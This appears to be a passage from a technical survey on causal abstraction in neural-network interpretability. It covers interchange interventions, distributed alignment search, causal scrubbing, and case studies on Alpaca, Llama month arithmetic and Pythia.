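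Whether a summary variable is acceptable can depend on what else is in the model. Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers in their example so that the risk of heart disease is 10%, 30% or 80% for low, medium or high total cholesterol, whatever the mix of HDL and LDL. Total cholesterol is then a valid cause of heart disease. But the example also includes a second disease, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL, so a model that includes this disease still needs to separate the two types of cholesterol. The claim "total cholesterol is a real causal variable" is therefore incomplete in the same way as the earlier claim "this network compares the pairs".

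### Variables that change places

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under "a few minor technical conditions" that they did not specify. If they were right, nobody would need to require separate groups, because strong abstraction, which takes all interventions into account, would already guarantee them.

John Wentworth, in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, argues that the conjecture is probably wrong, using a fluid as an example. One detailed description of a fluid tracks each particle's position and momentum. Another divides space into small regions and records the mass and momentum in each. Wentworth treats the two as equivalent because they contain the same information. The usual high-level model of a fluid, with a density and a flow at each place, is a constructive abstraction of the description by regions but not of the description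 by particles. The particles at any given place change over time, so no fixed grouping of particles can determine the density there.

In the comments below the article, Wentworth withdrew the example as a counterexample to the conjecture because the fluid model is not even a τ-abstraction of the particles. He did not explain why, but the pixel grid suggests one reason the fluid model cannot be a strong abstraction. Holding the mass in one region at a chosen value requires fixing the position of every particle, since any particle left free might be in that region. This also fixes the mass in all the other regions, so no intervention on the particles corresponds to changing the mass in one region alone.

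After the withdrawal, this example is no longer a counterexample to the conjecture, but it is a more serious objection to the definitions. A physicist would call the fluid model a good description of the particles, yet it is neither a strong nor a constructive abstraction of them. Wentworth concluded that τ-abstraction applies much less widely than he had first thought.

He then proposed another counterexample, in which a system scrambles its variables and another variable records the scrambling. He was "pretty sure" that it worked and invited readers to find a flaw, but the discussion ended there. An earlier commenter, who was working with the philosopher Frederick Eberhardt, had found that each of their attempts at a counterexample either was not a strong abstraction or contained a causal loop.

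In a small version of the scrambling example, two sensors each read 0 or 1 and send their readings down two wires. A selector with two positions, straight and crossed, determines which wire carries which reading. The low-level model has five variables: the two sensors, the selector and the two wires. The high-level model has four: the two sensors and, for each sensor, a delivered reading that copies it. To obtain the delivered reading for sensor 1, τ takes the value of the first wire if the selector is set to straight and the value of the second wire if it is set to crossed.

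This is a strong abstraction:

- Holding the selector in either position corresponds to doing nothing, and both readings still arrive correctly.
- Holding the selector at straight and the first wire at 1 corresponds to holding the first delivered reading at 1. The second reading is unaffected, as the high-level model predicts.
- Holding only the first wire at 1 has no counterpart, because the wire could be carrying either reading.
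- Holding both wires at 1 corresponds to holding both delivered readings at 1. Holding them at different values has no counterpart unless the selector is held too.

Adding interventions on the sensors changes nothing, and every high-level intervention corresponds to a low-level one. Yet each delivered reading depends on the selector and both wires, so the two readings do not have separate groups of low-level variables. No other choice of τ fixes this. Each high-level sensor must always agree with its delivered reading, and since the two must come from different low-level variables, each pair needs a wire. But what a wire carries depends on both sensors and the selector, so the first pair would use up those three variables and one wire, leaving only the other wire for the two variables in the second pair.

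The conjecture is therefore false without extra conditions. Some condition could presumably exclude the selector, but it would be a substantial one, because it would have to rule out systems in which one variable determines where another is stored. Computers routinely move data around their memory in this way.

Defenders of constructive abstraction have two replies. The first is to merge the high-level variables that share parts. If a single variable represents the pair of delivered readings, its group contains the selector and both wires. The model is then constructive, but it no longer treats the readings as separate causes. The second reply is to describe the low-level system with better variables, such as regions instead of particles for the fluid. This makes the definition somewhat less appealing, because whether a high-level model is faithful now depends on the choice of low-level description.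 Wentworth suggested letting the groups depend on the state of the system. That would admit the selector, but a variable's location in the system would then change from one moment to the next.

### Which changes of description are harmless

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out exactly how much a system can be re-described before a constructive abstraction of it stops holding. Their question comes from machine learning, where two networks trained on the same data may each represent a concept in a block of several numbers, but the numbers may be quite different. For some training methods, researchers have proved block identifiability, which means that any two successful networks will have the same blocks, up to their order and an invertible change within each block. These proofs don't establish whether changing a block has the same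 causal meaning in both networks.

Some changes of description make an invertible change within each block and then reorder the individual numbers. Zaghw and colleagues prove that such a change preserves every constructive abstraction built on the given blocks, provided that the record of which block belongs to which concept is updated as well. They also prove that any other invertible change breaks at least one such abstraction.

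Their example of a harmful change has two variables, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1, and each a block of its own. The new variables are Y1, which is 1 when X1 and X2 differ, and Y2, which equals X2. No information is lost, since X1 is 1 exactly when Y1 and Y2 differ. But holding X1 at 0 now means setting Y1 to whatever value Y2 has, rather than to a chosen value. The high-level variable that used to depend on X1 alone now depends on both Y1 and Y2. The two levels still match as an exact transformation if copying Y2's value to Y1 counts as an intervention, but the high-level variables no longer correspond to separate groups of low-level variables.

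Some abstractions can remain valid under a change that mixes blocks. Suppose the blocks are {X1, X2} and {X3, X4}, and the high-level model records only whether the two values in each block differ. Flipping both X1 and X2 whenever X3 is 1 mixes the blocks, but it leaves the high-level variables unchanged because flipping both values doesn't affect whether they differ. The theorem therefore gives a guarantee for all abstractions on the same blocks, and someone interested in only one high-level model may be able to allow a wider range of changes.

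The experiment in the same paper is small. The researchers generated data from four synthetic factors in two pairs and trained eleven autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, each with two blocks of two numbers. One network served as the reference, and only four of the other ten reconstructed the data well enough to keep. The researchers chose a new value for a concept, found the smallest edit to the reference network's block that would produce it, and translated that edit for the four networks they had kept. The outputs matched the correct ones with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for those networks' ordinary reconstructions. The edits transferred well, but the conditions were favourable because the networks' architecture matched the process that generated the data, and the researchers used labelled examples to find out which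 block represented which concept. The theorem also assumes that the blocks and an exact abstraction are already known, and finding them in a real network is harder.

### Summaries that lose something important

Another objection is that the same-effect condition is too demanding for most summaries people use. Xia and Bareinboim point out that researchers generally assume the condition when they apply abstractions, but can rarely check it because they don't know the true low-level model. Compressing data discards information, and the condition fails if any of that information affects a later variable. Similarly, Spirtes and Scheines point out that total cholesterol has an unambiguous effect on heart disease only if two probabilities happen to be exactly equal. Vote totals and computer programs follow rules that make some details irrelevant, but diets have no such rules.

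Xia and Bareinboim propose keeping the separate groups and dropping the condition. In their example, two insurance companies each sell two cheap plans (1 and 2) and one expensive plan (3). Each company approves a claim with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, but 0.1 under plan 2. Half of each company's customers have plan 3. At the first company, 40% have plan 1 and 10% have plan 2, and at the second these shares are reversed. A data scientist who records only "cheap" or "expensive" cannot determine how a cheap plan affects the chance of approval, since that chance could be 0.9 or 0.1.

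Their solution is to treat "give this customer a cheap plan" as a lottery between plans 1 and 2, with the odds that each company's customers actually face. At the first company, four in five cheap plans are plan 1, so the probability of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At the second it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If the companies are equally common, as the example specifies, the overall probability is 0.5. (Xia and Bareinboim print 0.596, having weighted the companies 70 to 30 by mistake.)

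Xia and Bareinboim call the result a projected abstraction. It splits each variable into a part that the high-level model keeps, such as "cheap", and a part that it drops, such as which cheap plan it was. The dropped part becomes an exogenous variable. They give a procedure for building such a model from any low-level model and any map with separate groups. They prove that the model yields the correct result for every high-level query, including counterfactual ones, as long as each high-level intervention is interpreted as the lottery.

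The drawback is a more complicated causal graph. In the detailed model, the company influences approval only through the plan. The simplified model also needs a direct arrow from the company to approval, because knowing the company helps predict which cheap plan a customer has. Similarly, if a lossy variable has two effects, the simplified model must allow for a hidden common cause of both. This applies to total cholesterol when the model includes both heart disease and the second disease, since HDL influences both.

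Leaving out the extra arrows leads to wrong answers. In an experiment with coloured images of handwritten digits, Xia and Bareinboim reduced each image to "light" or "dark" and estimated how that value affected a label for the image's colour, given the digit. A model with the original arrows never learned the correct answer, no matter how much data it had. With the added arrows, the model's error kept falling as the data grew, and was lower than that of a model that used the full images.

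A projected abstraction is accurate for the usual mixture of low-level causes, so its usefulness depends on whether an intervention resembles that mixture. In Spirtes and Scheines's population, 73% of people with medium total cholesterol have high LDL, with a risk of 80%, and 27% have high HDL, with a risk of 10%. The lottery for "set total cholesterol to medium" therefore gives a risk of 0.73 × 80% + 0.27 × 10%, or about 61%. This figure is right for a policy that reproduces the existing mixture, but no individual combination of HDL and LDL has a risk of 61%. A doctor whose new drug works only by raising LDL should expect 80%, and cannot learn this from the model because it no longer distinguishes the two types.

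## The view that a network implements an algorithm when swapped internal states act as predicted

The definitions so far specify what a good pair of maps must achieve, but a researcher studying a trained network starts without either map. Nobody designed the network's internal states, so the researcher doesn't know which of them, if any, represent "the first pair matches". In 2021, Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and colleagues showed that constructive abstraction holds when interchange interventions on matched parts have the same effects in the algorithm and in the network. A researcher can therefore propose an algorithm and test it by swapping internal states.

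### From a definition to a score

The researcher has to specify only how the network's inputs and outputs correspond to the algorithm's, and which part of the network belongs to each intermediate variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues explain how to derive the rest of the state map. The researcher runs the network and the algorithm on the same input, then maps the state of each network part to the value of its variable. If two inputs put a part in the same state but give its variable different values, the map is inconsistent and the hypothesis fails immediately.

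If there is no contradiction, the researcher starts swapping states. Each swap needs a base input, on which the network runs, and a source input, which supplies the replacement state. With three possible shapes, the pair-comparison task has 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to swap one of the two comparisons and 81³ = 531,441 ways to swap both.

Trained networks rarely pass every such test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output is the one the algorithm predicts. For an algorithm A with k swapped variables and a network N,

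IIA = (1 / |I|ᵏ⁺¹) × Σ [τ(N(b; s₁, …, sₖ)) = A(b; s₁, …, sₖ)].

Here I is the set of inputs, and the sum runs over every choice of a base input b and sources s₁ to sₖ. N(b; s₁, …, sₖ) is the network's output on b after the part of the network matched to each variable is set to the state it has on that variable's source. A(b; s₁, …, sₖ) is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. τ maps the network's output to one of the algorithm's answers. The square bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. In practice there are usually too many combinations to test them all, so researchers test a sample.

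If every source is the same as the base, the swap changes nothing, and IIA measures only how often the network and the algorithm give the same output. In general, IIA covers only interventions that copy states from real runs, and it compares only final outputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) therefore goes too far in interpreting a score of 1 for all variables as showing that "all possible interventions" have the same effect at both levels. A swapped part can also score well even if the network doesn't normally use it.

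### Why single neurons are usually the wrong parts

In the hand-built network that compares two pairs, each comparison had its own two units. Training doesn't produce such tidy arrangements. Connectionist researchers of the 1980s, including Paul Smolensky, argued that one neuron can help represent several concepts, with each concept spread over many neurons.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network that has only two hidden neurons. It computes "x1 and x2" for inputs of 0 (false) or 1 (true). Its hidden neurons are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

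h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2 and h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2.

The network answers "true" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero.

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

The proposed algorithm has a variable V1 that copies x1, a variable V2 that copies x2, and an output that is true if both variables are true. The hypothesis is that h1 corresponds to V1 and h2 to V2. We test it by running the network on the base input 0, 1 with h1 replaced by its value from a run on 1, 1. The same swap in the algorithm makes V1 and V2 both true, so the algorithm predicts "true". But the network now has h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 0.94, which gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so it outputs "false". The hypothesis therefore fails, even though the network gives the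 right output on all four inputs.

The hypothesis was wrong only about where the variables are. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives two new quantities,

y1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2 and y2 = 0.94h2 − 0.34h1,

which equal x1 and x2. Now repeat the swap with y1 in place of h1. The base has y1 = 0 and y2 = 1, and the source supplies y1 = 1. Turning 1, 1 back into neuron values gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, and the network answers "true", as predicted.

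A rotation like this is a translation, a re-description of the low-level variables that loses no information because it can be inverted. But an intervention on a new variable may not fix the value of any neuron. Holding y1 at 1, for example, gives the neurons new rules, h1 = 0.94 − 0.34x2 and h2 = 0.34 + 0.94x2, so both still respond to the second input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extend the theory to cover such interventions. They prove that a translated model is always an exact transformation of the original. They also prove that translated interventions combine like ordinary ones, so interventions on y1 and y2 give the same result in either order.

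In Geiger, Harding and Icard's criterion, a high-level model H is an abstraction-under-translation of a low-level model L if H is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of L. The researcher first re-describes the low-level variables and then sorts the new variables into separate groups. The order matters because h1 and h2 each contain some information about both inputs, so sorting the neurons first would leave the two variables mixed together. The three propose that for any physical system, implementing a computation means having the algorithm as an abstraction-under-translation.

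Mixing blocks can damage an existing abstraction, as Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger's theorem shows, but it is useful here because it can uncover an abstraction that is not apparent in the original variables.

It can also uncover abstractions that some people would reject. One example comes from the circuit with an idle variable D1, which always equals B1 although nothing depends on it. Taking D1 as B1, and defining B2 as 1 when D1 and D2 are equal, gives an invertible translation that turns the circuit into the three-comparison algorithm. To hold B1 at 0, an experimenter holds D1 at 0 and also rewires D2 so that it is 1 when A3 and A4 differ. On the input 0, 0, 1, 0 the output then becomes 1, as the algorithm predicts, whereas swapping D1 alone did not produce this output. Whether rewiring D2 still counts as "changing the first comparison" depends on which translations are permitted. Most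 work on neural networks allows only linear ones, such as rotations. Some limit is necessary because unrestricted translations would match almost any network to any algorithm.

### Learning where the variables are

Even if only rotations are allowed, there are infinitely many, and nobody can guess the right one for a layer with thousands of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds a rotation by gradient descent, the method also used to train the networks.

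1. Fix the algorithm and the network. Neither changes from here on.
2. Choose a layer, and choose how many dimensions each of the algorithm's variables should get. The layer's d neurons form a d-dimensional space, and a variable's share of it is a subspace.
3. Make training examples. Each has a base input, one or more source inputs, the variables to swap, and the output that the algorithm gives after the swap.
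4. Start with an arbitrary rotation matrix R. Run the network on the base and the source, and rotate both sets of neuron values with R. Overwrite the variable's dimensions in the base with those from the source, rotate back, and let the rest of the network run.
5. Measure how far the network's output is from the algorithm's. Adjust R slightly to reduce the difference, and repeat steps 4 and 5 with many examples.
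6. Compute IIA on pairs of inputs that played no part in the training.

For one variable, step 4 replaces the layer's values h_b on the base input with

R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s),

where h_s holds the layer's values on the source input, P₁ keeps only the variable's own dimensions, and P₀ keeps only the others. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls this order of work "what-then-where", since the researcher chooses an algorithm first and looks for its location afterwards. If the search fails, the algorithm may be absent, or it may be in another layer or in a form that no rotation can isolate.

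The dimensions that belong to no high-level variable keep their values from the base input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as a "causally irrelevant subspace". They are unmapped variables, and the hypothesis includes the claim that they are irrelevant.

Gradient descent is also much faster than exhaustive search. Geiger, Wu and colleagues estimate that trying every way to pick 16 neurons from a layer of 32 would take 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 19 years, while DAS took 502 seconds.

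### The first results, on small networks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first applied DAS to the pair-comparison task, which they call hierarchical equality. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 1.92 million examples in which each object was a random vector. The network scored 100% even on objects absent from the training data. They then evaluated the algorithm that makes both comparisons alongside two others that solve the task equally well. One computes only the first comparison as an intermediate step, and the other stores only the identity of the first object.

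| Search in the first hidden layer | Both comparisons | First comparison only | Identity of first object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rotation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Best window of adjacent neurons | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Chance is 0.50 because the answers were balanced. No grouping of neurons came near a perfect score, but a rotation matched both comparisons on every swap. In the second layer, the best rotation for both comparisons reached only 0.67, and in the third only 0.53. The two comparisons can therefore be separated early in the network but not later, as one would expect if the later layers had already combined them.

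The search over neurons was narrow. It covered only windows of neighbouring neurons, and neighbours in such a layer have no special connection. The groups derived from the learned rotation did better, at 0.73, so the window search had missed good candidates. Also, the published scores are for the examples used to train the rotation, although the researchers also made 19,200 test pairs. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation with 640,000 training examples and layers of at most 32 neurons, but held-out scores would have been better evidence.

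A second experiment shows why even a perfect score can mislead. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. For instance, someone in a taxi is also in a car, but "not playing sitars" doesn't imply "not playing instruments". The proposed algorithm has one variable for the relation between the two words and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS found a perfect match in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers.

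The researchers then searched inside the subspace for the word relation and found a smaller subspace that carried the identity of one word, with an IIA of 0.98. The network was apparently storing the two words side by side. Copying both words from another run also copies the relation between them, so the swap works even if the network has not yet computed the relation. In the pair-comparison network, the same search for the first object's identity gave an IIA of 0.51, so that network had replaced the objects' identities with the result of the comparison.

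### Alpaca and the price limits

Two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied a much larger network, Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained to follow instructions. They told it to say yes only if an item's cost was between two given prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. Alpaca got 85% of these questions right.

With 4,096 dimensions per layer, choosing the subspace size by trial and error was impractical, so the researchers made the boundaries of each subspace adjustable too. Early in training, a dimension can belong partly to a variable, but the boundaries sharpen until each dimension belongs to the variable entirely or not at all. In successful runs, a variable ended up with 5–10% of the layer's dimensions.

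They tested four algorithms, all of which answer every question correctly.

| Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| The two limits, stored together as one interval | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

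The random rotations matter for reading this table. A score of 0.72 sounds respectable, but an arbitrary subspace already scores about 0.60, because many swaps leave the correct answer unchanged. If 0.60 counts as nothing and Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85 as the ceiling, the last two algorithms get less than halfway. The first two reach the ceiling. (IIA can exceed ordinary accuracy when a swap happens to put the network in a better state.)

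The best evidence came from reusing the learned rotations on new questions. A rotation trained only on the limits $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.95 with the limits $2.51 and $5.51. Rotations for the second algorithm scored 0.83 both with irrelevant text before the question and with the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". A rotation that only made Alpaca more likely to say "yes" would have failed the last test.

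The same search on a network of this size with random weights reached an IIA of up to 0.69, slightly above the 0.66 that a constant answer would get. That gain disappeared when the researchers changed the questions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had earlier found that DAS also raised IIA on random networks whose hidden layers were far larger than their inputs. A large layer contains so many directions that some will affect the output by chance, so a high score on the training questions is weak evidence by itself.

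Wu and colleagues' results support the claim that Alpaca contains states that act like the two price checks in most swaps and in many wordings. This is weaker than their conclusion that Alpaca solves the task because it implements a simple algorithm with these checks as its two yes-or-no variables. The algorithm never makes a mistake, but Alpaca gets 15% of the questions wrong. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca had answered incorrectly, IIA was still 0.71, which suggests that it used similar states when it failed.

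### Causal scrubbing and other relatives

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a different test, causal scrubbing. It changes everything that should not matter under the hypothesis and checks that the output stays the same, whereas an interchange intervention changes something that should matter and checks for the predicted change in the output.

The hypothesis specifies which connections in the network matter and what each part computes. Starting at the output and working back, the procedure replaces the value carried by every connection with the value it has on a randomly chosen input. If the connection is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the procedure can choose any input. If the connection matters, the procedure chooses only among inputs that are equivalent to the original input under the hypothesis. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after these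 replacements.

In the pair-comparison network, let the base input be 0, 0, 1, 0, where only the first pair matches and the answer is 0. According to the algorithm, only the final answer matters at the output, so the procedure may switch to any other input with the answer 0, such as 1, 0, 1, 1, where only the second pair matches. The procedure can then take the units for the first pair from 0, 1, 0, 0, where the first pair also differs, and those for the second pair from 1, 1, 0, 0, where the second pair also matches. The network should still answer 0, even though its internal states come from different inputs. The hand-built network does, but a network that relied on which objects were in the pairs would make mistakes.

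Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025) point out that causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs are equivalent. The test involves no interventions on the algorithm itself, so it doesn't establish that particular changes in the network match particular changes in the algorithm.

Their paper describes most other ways of studying a network's internals in the same terms.

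| Method | What the researcher does | Place in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copies an internal state from another run | Usually an interchange intervention |
| Path patching | Copies a state but lets it affect only chosen later parts | Interchange interventions that use the results of earlier ones |
| Ablation | Replaces a state with zero, an average or noise | Tests a model with three variables: the input, the output, and whether the part is intact |
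| Causal scrubbing | Replaces every connection, as above | Tests a model with the same three variables |
| Sparse autoencoder | Trains a second network to re-describe a layer as many features, few of them active at once | An approximate translation, since the re-description always loses something |
| Activation steering | Adds a vector to a layer to push behaviour in some direction | An intervention that can create states no input would produce |

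The common language makes it easier to see what each method can establish. A successful ablation can show that a network uses a concept, but not how, because the three-variable model has no variable for the concept's values. Steering can succeed with a vector that is the same for every input, which gives control over the network without revealing how it normally reaches an answer. The same language covers IIA, which is one of many possible scores. A researcher can choose another measure of how close two outputs are, give some interventions more weight, or report the worst case instead of the average.

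Finding the parts a network uses is different from finding its algorithm, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The study used activation patching to extract circuits, small sets of connections that are enough for a task, from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence. Circuits extracted with rare words differed from those extracted with common words, and even repeated extractions with the same kind of word gave different circuits. But each kind of circuit also worked on the other kind of word, and interchange interventions showed that internal states from one kind of word could replace those from the other. This suggests that the models used one mechanism for both. A list of connections is therefore a poor guide to what a network computes, unless someone also tests what happens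 when internal states are swapped between conditions.

### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used DAS to choose between two algorithms that Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, might use to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model might start at August on a circle of months and move six places round. Earlier research made this plausible, because it found that language models represent the months as points on a circle and that small networks trained on clock arithmetic learn to use such circles. Alternatively, the model might add 6 to 8, the number for August, to get 14, as it would in a sum, and then convert 14 into February.

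Llama's mistakes already hint at the second algorithm. It got every question right when the sum was at most 12, but 55% right when the answer wrapped past December. Moving around a circle doesn't by itself explain this gap, because the step from December to January is the same as any other.

The researchers wrote the second algorithm as a causal model with variables for the number of the month, the offset (six in this example) and their sum. The same model covers weekdays if 12 is replaced with 7, hours of the day if it is replaced with 24, and plain addition if the limit is removed. They then proceeded in three stages.

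To find where Llama combines the two numbers, DAS was trained separately for each task and variable at every layer, with subspaces of up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition. For example, one swap copied the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", after which Llama should answer December. Just before the block of neurons in layer 18, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time, both for the starting month, day or hour and for the offset. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the answer began to work almost perfectly. Plain addition showed the same pattern in the same layer. These results show where the calculation happens, but not which algorithm it follows.

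The two algorithms differ on what the layer holds after the calculation. The first represents 3 and 15 as the same point on a circle, March, while the second represents them as different numbers. To test this, the researchers copied the state from a question about months into an addition problem. Llama then answered with the sum, such as 14 for six months after August, in more than 60% of cases, and never with a month. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 led to different numbers. In the other direction, copying the state from "6+8=" into a question about months made Llama answer February. Such swaps worked about as often as Llama normally answers questions about months correctly, and at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours.

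These cross-task results are better evidence than the near-perfect scores of the first stage, even though the percentages are lower. The researchers had trained each subspace to make swaps succeed within a single task. That training did not reward swaps between months and sums, so their success confirmed a prediction. The number 14 is also a very specific outcome for a swap from a question about August.

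Earlier work had found that language models represent numbers by their position in several repeating cycles, with lengths such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. For the sum 22, the position in the cycle of 2 shows that the number is even, and the position in the cycle of 10 shows that its final digit is 2. The researchers found these cycles in layer 18 for all four tasks, but found no cycle of 12 for months or 7 for weekdays. Only 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in the block, seemed to perform most of the computation. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the block's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%.

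The case for addition is strong, but the algorithm accounts for only part of what Llama does. More than a third of the swaps from months into addition did not give the predicted sum, even when the researchers also accepted answers that were exactly 100 too high. Such errors, like 114 instead of 14, were common, and the researchers suggest that Llama may leave the hundreds digit unset because questions about months never require one. To steer answers through the cycles alone, they had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that later layers also use something else. The set of 28 neurons probably omits some that handle longer cycles, since most of the remaining errors involved large numbers.

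The biggest gap is that Feucht and colleagues did not study how Llama carries out the second half of the algorithm, turning 14 into February. Llama seems to make its mistakes in this step. For questions about months that Llama had answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October (a sum of 30), swaps into addition still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. The algorithm always converts 30 into June, but Llama often doesn't. The researchers also tested only one model and only questions that count forwards, so the results don't show how Llama works out which month came four months before July.

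## How flexible the map between levels may be

The searches for algorithms in Alpaca and Llama considered only rotations of a layer, and their results depend on that restriction. Abstraction-under-translation itself permits any invertible re-description of the low-level variables, however complicated. Philosophers argued about the same freedom decades earlier, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

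### From rocks to networks

An early answer was that an object carries out a computation if some mapping from its physical states to the computation's states makes the steps of the two match. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, by this standard, almost any object carries out almost any computation. Suppose a rock warms from 20.1 to 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees while a signal goes from red to green to red to green. If we map 20.1 and 20.3 to red, and 20.2 and 20.4 to green, the rock goes through the same steps as the signal. Other mappings would match the rock to any other machine that runs for four steps.

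David Chalmers replied in 1996 with stricter conditions. As Geiger, Harding and Icard summarise the reply, a computational state has several components, the object must have a part for each of them, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. The match must also hold in circumstances that did not occur. The rock fails this last condition because, if somebody cooled it from 20.3 degrees to 20.1, red would follow red, which never happens in the signal.

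Causal abstraction imposes both of Chalmers's requirements, since each high-level variable gets its own group of low-level variables and the two levels must agree under interventions. Even so, it is vulnerable to arguments like Putnam's when the translations between levels are unrestricted.

### Any algorithm in any competent network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, given five assumptions:

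1. The inputs are countable, which means that one could list them one by one. Texts and digital images qualify, but arbitrary real numbers don't.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different states.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
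5. The network gives the right answers.

The match covers every intervention that copies values from real runs, so IIA is exactly 1. For language models, the assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, satisfies the second assumption almost surely when its weights are random and its arithmetic is exact. The third can fail in some models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

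A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network does the pair-comparison task by looking up the answer for each of the sixteen inputs in a table. Its hidden layer has two neurons. The first, u, holds that answer, and the output copies it. The second, v, holds the number of the input, from 0 to 15, and nothing depends on it. The network never compares the items in a pair, but a suitable translation matches it perfectly to the algorithm that makes the two comparisons B1 and B2.

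The translation replaces u and v with two new numbers, y1 and y2, which both equal k on an ordinary run with input number k. Each therefore identifies the whole input, including whether its first pair matches and whether its second pair matches. We let y1 stand for B1 and y2 for B2.

If the base input is 0, 0, 1, 0 and the source is 1, 0, 0, 0, which are 2 and 8 in binary, copying y1 from the source turns (2, 2) into (8, 2). No ordinary run produces two different numbers, so we are still free to decide which neuron values (8, 2) corresponds to. The first pair of input 8 differs, and so does the second pair of input 2, so the algorithm's answer after the swap is 1. We let (8, 2) correspond to u = 1 and to some value of v that no run uses, such as 230. The network's output copies u, so it matches the algorithm's answer.

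The same trick works for all 240 combinations of two different numbers. The translation remains invertible as long as each combination gets its own value of v. Every swap then succeeds, but only because we compared the numbers ourselves when we built the translation.

The general proof does this one layer at a time. Because the inputs are countable, runs and swaps can produce only countably many states, while a neuron can hold uncountably many values. There are always enough numbers to give each state a unique label in every coordinate, and enough unused states that lead to whichever answer the algorithm requires. The spare neuron in each layer preserves the information that later variables need.

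Such a translation requires complete knowledge of both the network and the algorithm, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of "extreme overfitting". The theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn one from examples, so they also tried learning one.

### High scores without the skill

Their experiments compared three kinds of map: one that used the neurons as they are, a linear map like the rotations in DAS, and a reversible neural network, which can transform a layer's space nonlinearly without losing information. They trained each map to make swaps succeed and tested it on swaps outside the training data.

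The first task was again to compare two pairs. With linear maps, IIA for the two comparisons fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer reversible network, it was close to perfect in all three layers. The drop therefore shows only that no rotation can separate the two comparisons in the third layer, though it had looked like evidence that the later layers no longer kept them apart. Among 1.28 million inputs, no two produced the same state in a layer, so the information needed to work out both comparisons was still present, and a flexible map could use it.

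The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a random network doesn't solve the task and the inputs were real numbers. The high score is possible because these tests always involved a swap. An invertible map can't change a network's output without a swap, but it can assign almost any output to the mixed states that swaps create. Reporting a network's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA would show that a random network doesn't solve the task, but it wouldn't help to choose between two algorithms for a network that does.

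The second task used Pythia, a family of language models that researchers can inspect at many stages of training. A sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something but stops before naming the recipient. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and the algorithm outputs the other name.

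Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task, but the flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. They also matched it to the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task, although IIA was lower than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the states of these small models become harder for the map to separate.

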